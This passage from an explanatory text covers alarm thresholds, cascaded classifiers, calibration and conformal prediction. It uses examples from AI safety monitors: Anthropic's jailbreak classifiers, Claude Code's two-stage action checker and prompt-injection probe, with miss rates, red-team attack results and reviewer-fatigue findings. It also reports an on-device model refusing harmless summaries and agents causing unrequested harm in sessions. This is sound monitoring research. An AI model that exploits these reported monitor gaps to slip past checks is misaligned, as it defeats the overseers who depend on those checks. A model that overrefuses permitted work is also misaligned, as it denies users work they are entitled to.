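| 0.1% | 9.5 | 499.5 | 2% | 1,000 | 2,586 |

When 1 percent of inputs are bad, five out of six alarms are false, yet the signal still cuts the total cost by two thirds. When only 0.1 percent are bad, reviewing the alarms costs more than the errors would. For half of the alarms to be correct when 1 percent of inputs are bad, engineers would have to reduce the false-alarm rate from 5 percent to about 1 percent while still catching as many bad inputs.

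### A cheap filter before a costly check

A second check can remove many of the false alarms. In the middle row of the table, the first filter flags 590 of 10,000 inputs, of which 95 are bad and 495 are good. If a slower check confirms 90 percent of the bad ones and wrongly confirms 2 percent of the good ones, about 86 correct alarms and 10 false ones remain, so about 90 percent of the final alarms are correct. The slower check runs on only about 6 percent of the inputs.

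The second check can't catch bad inputs that the first filter let through, and it misses some of those it receives, so the total missed in this example rises from 5 to about 14. Engineers therefore usually set the first filter to miss very few bad inputs and accept its false alarms. They also have to measure the second check on inputs that the first filter flagged, because both may wrongly flag the same good inputs. If the second check wrongly confirmed 20 percent of the 495 good inputs, fewer than half of the final alarms would be right.

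*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this type at Anthropic. The system detects users who try to get information about weapons from the language model Claude, but the same arithmetic applies to detecting unreliable documents. In an early version, the first classifier used a third as much compute as the second and passed on about 10 percent of traffic. The average compute was therefore 1/3 + 0.1 ≈ 0.43 times that of running the second classifier on everything.

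A linear probe then replaced the first classifier. The probe reads hidden states that Claude computes anyway, so it adds almost no computation. In a month-long trial on real traffic, it passed about 5.5 percent of inputs to the second classifier, which cut the system's computation to roughly one-eighth of the early version's. For these inputs, the final score averages the logits of the probe and the classifier with nearly equal weights. In tests on earlier attack attempts, the average worked better than either score alone, probably because the probe and the classifier agreed with each other less than two classifiers did.

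The finished system refused 0.05 percent of traffic. Cunningham and colleagues compare this with the 0.38 percentage point increase in refusals that *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reported for an earlier system. But their own early version with two classifiers refused only 0.036 percent, so the probe saved computation without reducing refusals further. A refusal rate also doesn't show how many refusals were correct.

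*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a variant with two thresholds. The probe classifies inputs with very low or very high scores, and a language model that needs more compute classifies those in between. Engineers can control the total compute by widening or narrowing the gap between the thresholds.

### Filters for a coding agent

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives error rates for a two-stage check in Claude Code, an agent that runs commands on a user's computer. Before many of the riskier actions, a language model outputs a quick yes-or-no answer on whether to block the action. If the answer is yes, the model checks the action again with step-by-step reasoning.

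| Test | First stage | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Dangerous actions missed (52 real cases) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Data theft missed (1,000 artificial cases) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

If we assume that one action in 1,000 is dangerous, about 1 percent of the first stage's alarms would be correct, compared with 17 percent of the alarms left after both stages. The observed miss rate on real cases was also 17 percent, but with only 52 cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 percent.

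Anthropic also made false alarms less disruptive. When the system blocks an action, the session continues, and the agent receives the reason and can try another way. A person has to step in only after three blocks in a row or 20 in total. This lowers both R and F in the threshold formula, which justifies blocking actions that are less likely to be dangerous.

A separate probe checks tool outputs, such as web pages and files, before the agent reads them. If a text looks like a planted instruction, the probe adds a warning to distrust the text and return to the user's request. A mild response like this suits the signal because probes of this type can raise many false alarms on harmless text, as Kale and Vishwanath found for other probes.

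Neither this post nor Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives error rates for the probe itself. The later post reports that in a test by an outside company, Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attacks succeeded against any of three Claude models with the full set of checks. But without these checks, the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was already 0.09 percent, so the probe had almost no successful attacks to prevent.

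### Do people catch what they review?

The cost calculation assumed that a reviewer looks at the last alarm as carefully as the first. Anthropic tested this with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on coding tasks and had to approve or reject an agent's commands. Once per session, the researchers replaced the text of an approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent of testers rejected it, whereas an automatic check blocked 89 percent of the same commands. The testers caught about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

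With the costs from the heart example, reviewers who catch 13.6 percent of errors should see only answers that are at least 34 percent likely to be wrong. That threshold is probably too high, because the decline during the sessions suggests that people may examine each request more carefully when they receive fewer.

The company that sells the automatic check ran this study, and the testers had less to lose than they would have had on their own projects. The comparison also covers only dangerous commands, so it doesn't show how often people and the check stopped harmless ones. It measures people against a classifier and doesn't show whether people decide better when they see a warning. To test that for the ECG, researchers would have to show the warning to a random half of the doctors and compare the two groups' diagnoses.

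Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3 percent of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those with the automatic check. Users chose the mode themselves, so differences in their work may explain part of the gap.

### When confidence leaves no threshold to set

Some signals offer no useful threshold. Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026), in *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, tested the on-device language model that Apple provides to app developers, which has about 3 billion parameters. On factual questions, its average stated confidence was 98.8 percent, but 68 percent of its answers were wrong with a stated confidence of at least 80 percent. The AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones was 0.47, slightly worse than guessing.

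The model also gave confident answers to 69 percent of 110 questions with false premises, such as a question about a property of something that doesn't exist. It did refuse other requests, declining 18 percent of harmless requests to summarise a text. Users could not have recognised the errors by their style. A classifier using 15 visible features, including length, hedging and stated confidence, separated confident right answers from confident wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.55.

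Drawing five answers and withholding the result when they disagreed worked much better. On 76 questions with false premises, the share of confident answers fell from 75 to 3 percent. On 103 factual questions, accuracy rose from 43 to 83 percent of the answers given, but the system answered only 28 percent of the questions. It avoided 54 wrong answers and withheld 20 right ones. That trade-off is good for medical questions but perhaps poor for a quiz game. The method also takes five times as much computation.

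This check works when a model invents a different detail each time, but not when a false document leads it to repeat the same error, as in the Sydney Harbour Bridge example.

### Using confidence to decide when to search

Recalibrating the signal can also change what a threshold means. Chhikara (2026), in *Evaluating Confidence-Gated Retrieval with Matched Trajectory Replay*, tested a rule under which a model answers if its confidence is at least 0.7. Otherwise it fetches more documents, up to three times, and declines to answer if its confidence is still too low. He recorded each model's answer and stated confidence with zero to three batches of documents. He then replayed these records twice, once with the stated confidence and once with a calibrated version, so that only the confidence values differed.

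The table shows the results in percent, with stated confidence before the arrow and calibrated confidence after it.

| Model and questions | Questions answered | Right among those answered | Right among all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 4, HotpotQA | 100 → 56 | 42 → 83 | 42 → 46 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, HotpotQA | 100 → 89 | 71 → 89 | 71 → 79 |
| Qwen3-235B, HotpotQA | 100 → 95 | 61 → 80 | 61 → 76 |
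| Mistral Small 4, MuSiQue | 100 → 7 | 16 → 46 | 16 → 3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, MuSiQue | 91 → 36 | 50 → 80 | 46 → 29 |
| Qwen3-235B, MuSiQue | 95 → 65 | 44 → 60 | 42 → 39 |

Calibration always made the answers that models gave more accurate, but on the harder MuSiQue questions the models gave fewer right answers overall. The last column counts declining as no better than a wrong answer, although it is usually better in practice. For GPT-OSS on MuSiQue, calibration removed about 39 wrong answers and 17 right ones per 100 questions. If declining does no harm and we ignore the extra searches, calibration was worthwhile whenever the harm of a wrong answer is more than 0.43 times the benefit of a right one.

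The calibration also became outdated during the task. Chhikara had fitted it to answers given without documents, where it reduced the ECE to at most 2.5 percentage points. It still helped after one or two batches of documents, but after three it made the ECE worse for all three models. Mistral's ECE, for example, was 23.0 points with the calibration and 15.4 without it. The new documents had changed how confidence related to accuracy.

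Always fetching all three batches gave more right answers overall than either version of the rule, with 83 to 89 percent correct on HotpotQA and 55 to 62 percent on MuSiQue. Chhikara recommends estimating separately whether another search would improve the answer, because confidence only indicates how likely the current answer is to be right. These experiments probably overstate the benefit of searching in practice, because the prepared batches included the passages needed for the answer.

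### Conformal prediction, step by step

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad used conformal prediction to return sets of possible classes for true and false statements. The most common version, split conformal prediction, sets the threshold for including a class as follows:

1. Engineers set aside n labelled examples that the network has not trained on.
2. For each example, they calculate the score s = 1 − (probability of the correct class). A high score means that the network did badly.
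3. They choose an acceptable miss rate α, sort the scores and take the k-th smallest, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up. This score is the threshold q.
4. For a new input, they include every class whose probability is at least 1 − q.

Suppose nine patients have the scores 0.02, 0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.15, 0.22, 0.35, 0.60 and 0.90, and α is 0.2. Then k = 10 × 0.8 = 8, so q is 0.60 and the set includes every class with a probability of at least 0.40. If the heart network gives a new patient a probability of 0.9 for an enlarged heart, the set contains only that diagnosis. If the probability is 0.55, the set contains both "enlarged" and "normal", and the system can pass the case to a doctor.

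The set contains the correct class with a probability of at least 1 − α, however inaccurate the network is, because the guarantee depends only on the ranks of the scores. If the new patient comes from the same population as the other nine, the new score is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the order. It therefore has at least an 80 percent chance of being among the eight lowest, in which case the set contains the correct class. With too few examples, the set has to include every class. For α = 0.05 and nine patients, for example, k would be 10, but there are only nine scores.

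The guarantee holds for any network, but Huang notes that the sets tend to become uninformative when the model is weak. He also developed a method in which a small model handles some inputs and passes the rest to a larger one. The method's reliability is guaranteed only relative to the larger model, so the guarantee doesn't help if a false document misleads that model.

### Why the guarantee lapses

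If the nine patients had clean ECGs and the new one has a loose electrode, the new score is no longer equally likely to take each place in the ranking. If half of all noisy ECGs lead to scores above 0.60, for example, the sets contain the right diagnosis for only half of the patients with noisy ECGs, instead of the calculated 80 percent.

Including noisy ECGs among the labelled examples restores the coverage guarantee only on average across the mixture. For example, 95 percent coverage on 900 clean inputs and 45 percent on 100 noisy ones averages exactly 90 percent. The size of the prediction set may not reveal the problem either. If a false document leads a model to assign a probability of 0.95 to a wrong answer, the set may contain only that answer, making the model appear certain.

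Engineers have several ways to repair the method, each with its own requirements:

| Repair | What engineers do | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Separate thresholds | Calculate q for each known kind of input | They can recognise the kind in use and have labelled examples of it |
| Weighting | Count an example more if inputs like it have become more common | They know how much more common, and the right answer for a given input has not changed |
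| Adaptive adjustment | Change α after each result | Correct answers arrive soon after each prediction |

In the nine-patient example, suppose the two highest scores came from noisy ECGs and noise has become three times as common relative to clean recordings. Those two patients now count three times each, while the other seven and the new patient, whose ECG is clean, count once each. The total is 6 + 7 + 1 = 14, and q is the lowest score at which the running count reaches 11.2, which is 80 percent of the total. The count is 10 at a score of 0.60 and 13 at 0.90, so q rises to 0.90 and the set includes every class with a probability of at least 0.10. Weighting can't correct for a false document, because the document changes the relation between the model's input and the correct answer.

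Adaptive adjustment uses the rule

new α = old α + γ × (target − miss),

where "miss" is 1 if the last set left out the right answer and 0 if it didn't. With a target of 0.1 and γ = 0.01, each miss lowers α by 0.009 and each success raises it by 0.001. These changes balance when one set in ten misses. The rule works even if the inputs keep changing, but it guarantees only the average over a long period, so it can fail for several hours after a sensor breaks.

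In *Assessing Calibration and Conformal Coverage of SAR Perception Models under Sim-to-Real Shift*, Argüello Ron, Cruz Ulloa and colleagues tested these ideas on a network that helps search-and-rescue robots recognise four kinds of ground. They calibrated it on simulated images and used it on photographs. Both the split and the weighted versions returned all four kinds of ground for every image patch, which satisfies the guarantee but gives the robot no useful information. The network's probabilities were so concentrated that no intermediate threshold existed. Only adaptive adjustment gave smaller sets at every target they tried. Because the probabilities are so concentrated, it may do so by switching between very small sets and full ones, in which case the size of a particular set carries little information.

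### Detecting drift without correct answers

Adaptive adjustment requires knowing the correct answers soon after the model makes its predictions, but a hospital may confirm a diagnosis only months later, and people may never check most of a language model's answers. Engineers can still monitor quantities they can measure without labels, such as the share of inputs that trigger an alarm, the average confidence and the share of cases the system declines.

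With 1 percent bad inputs, the signal from the rarity calculation raises an alarm on 5.9 percent of inputs. If the share of bad inputs doubles, the alarm rate rises only to 6.8 percent. At 1,000 inputs a day, that is 68 alarms instead of 59, a difference that is hard to distinguish from the normal daily variation of about seven or eight. Over a week, the difference is 63 alarms against a normal variation of about 20, which is large enough to notice. However, a rise in false alarms from 5 to 6 percent of good inputs would have almost the same effect, so the alarm rate alone is not enough to identify the cause.

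Another method is to train a classifier to distinguish recent inputs from the original labelled ones. Argüello Ron and colleagues separated simulated images from photographs with an AUROC of 0.999, using only average colours and their variation. A high AUROC shows that the inputs have changed, but not that the answers have become worse. It also helps explain why weighting is difficult in this case, since hardly any simulated image resembles a photograph.

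Engineers should monitor how much a system leaves unanswered, because its ECE can be low even when it answers very little. On photographs, the ECE of their second network, which outlines objects in an image, fell from 0.448 to 0.035. But the ECE covered only the pixels the network had labelled, which were just 1 percent of the total, down from 6 percent in simulation.

Measures that don't use labels can miss false inputs entirely, as average confidence did when Liu, Wang and colleagues gave language models contradictory passages. Engineers therefore also need people to check a random sample of answers, including unflagged ones, because checking only flagged answers can't reveal what the signal misses. If a random sample of 300 unflagged answers contains no errors, engineers can be 95 percent confident that at most about 1 percent of unflagged answers are wrong. When correct answers arrive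 late, engineers should store the signal with each prediction so that they can later score the signal on inputs from that period.

They can also insert inputs they know to be bad, such as an ECG with artificial noise or a document with a planted error, and count how many the signal catches. This measures detection directly, but only for faults someone thought of. For hostile inputs, the examples have to keep changing. Anthropic had the company Apollo Research attack its automatic check, and then improved the check. Apollo repeated the test with attacks Anthropic had never seen. The improved check caught about half of the attacks the earlier version had missed, but missed about 2 percent of those the earlier version had caught.
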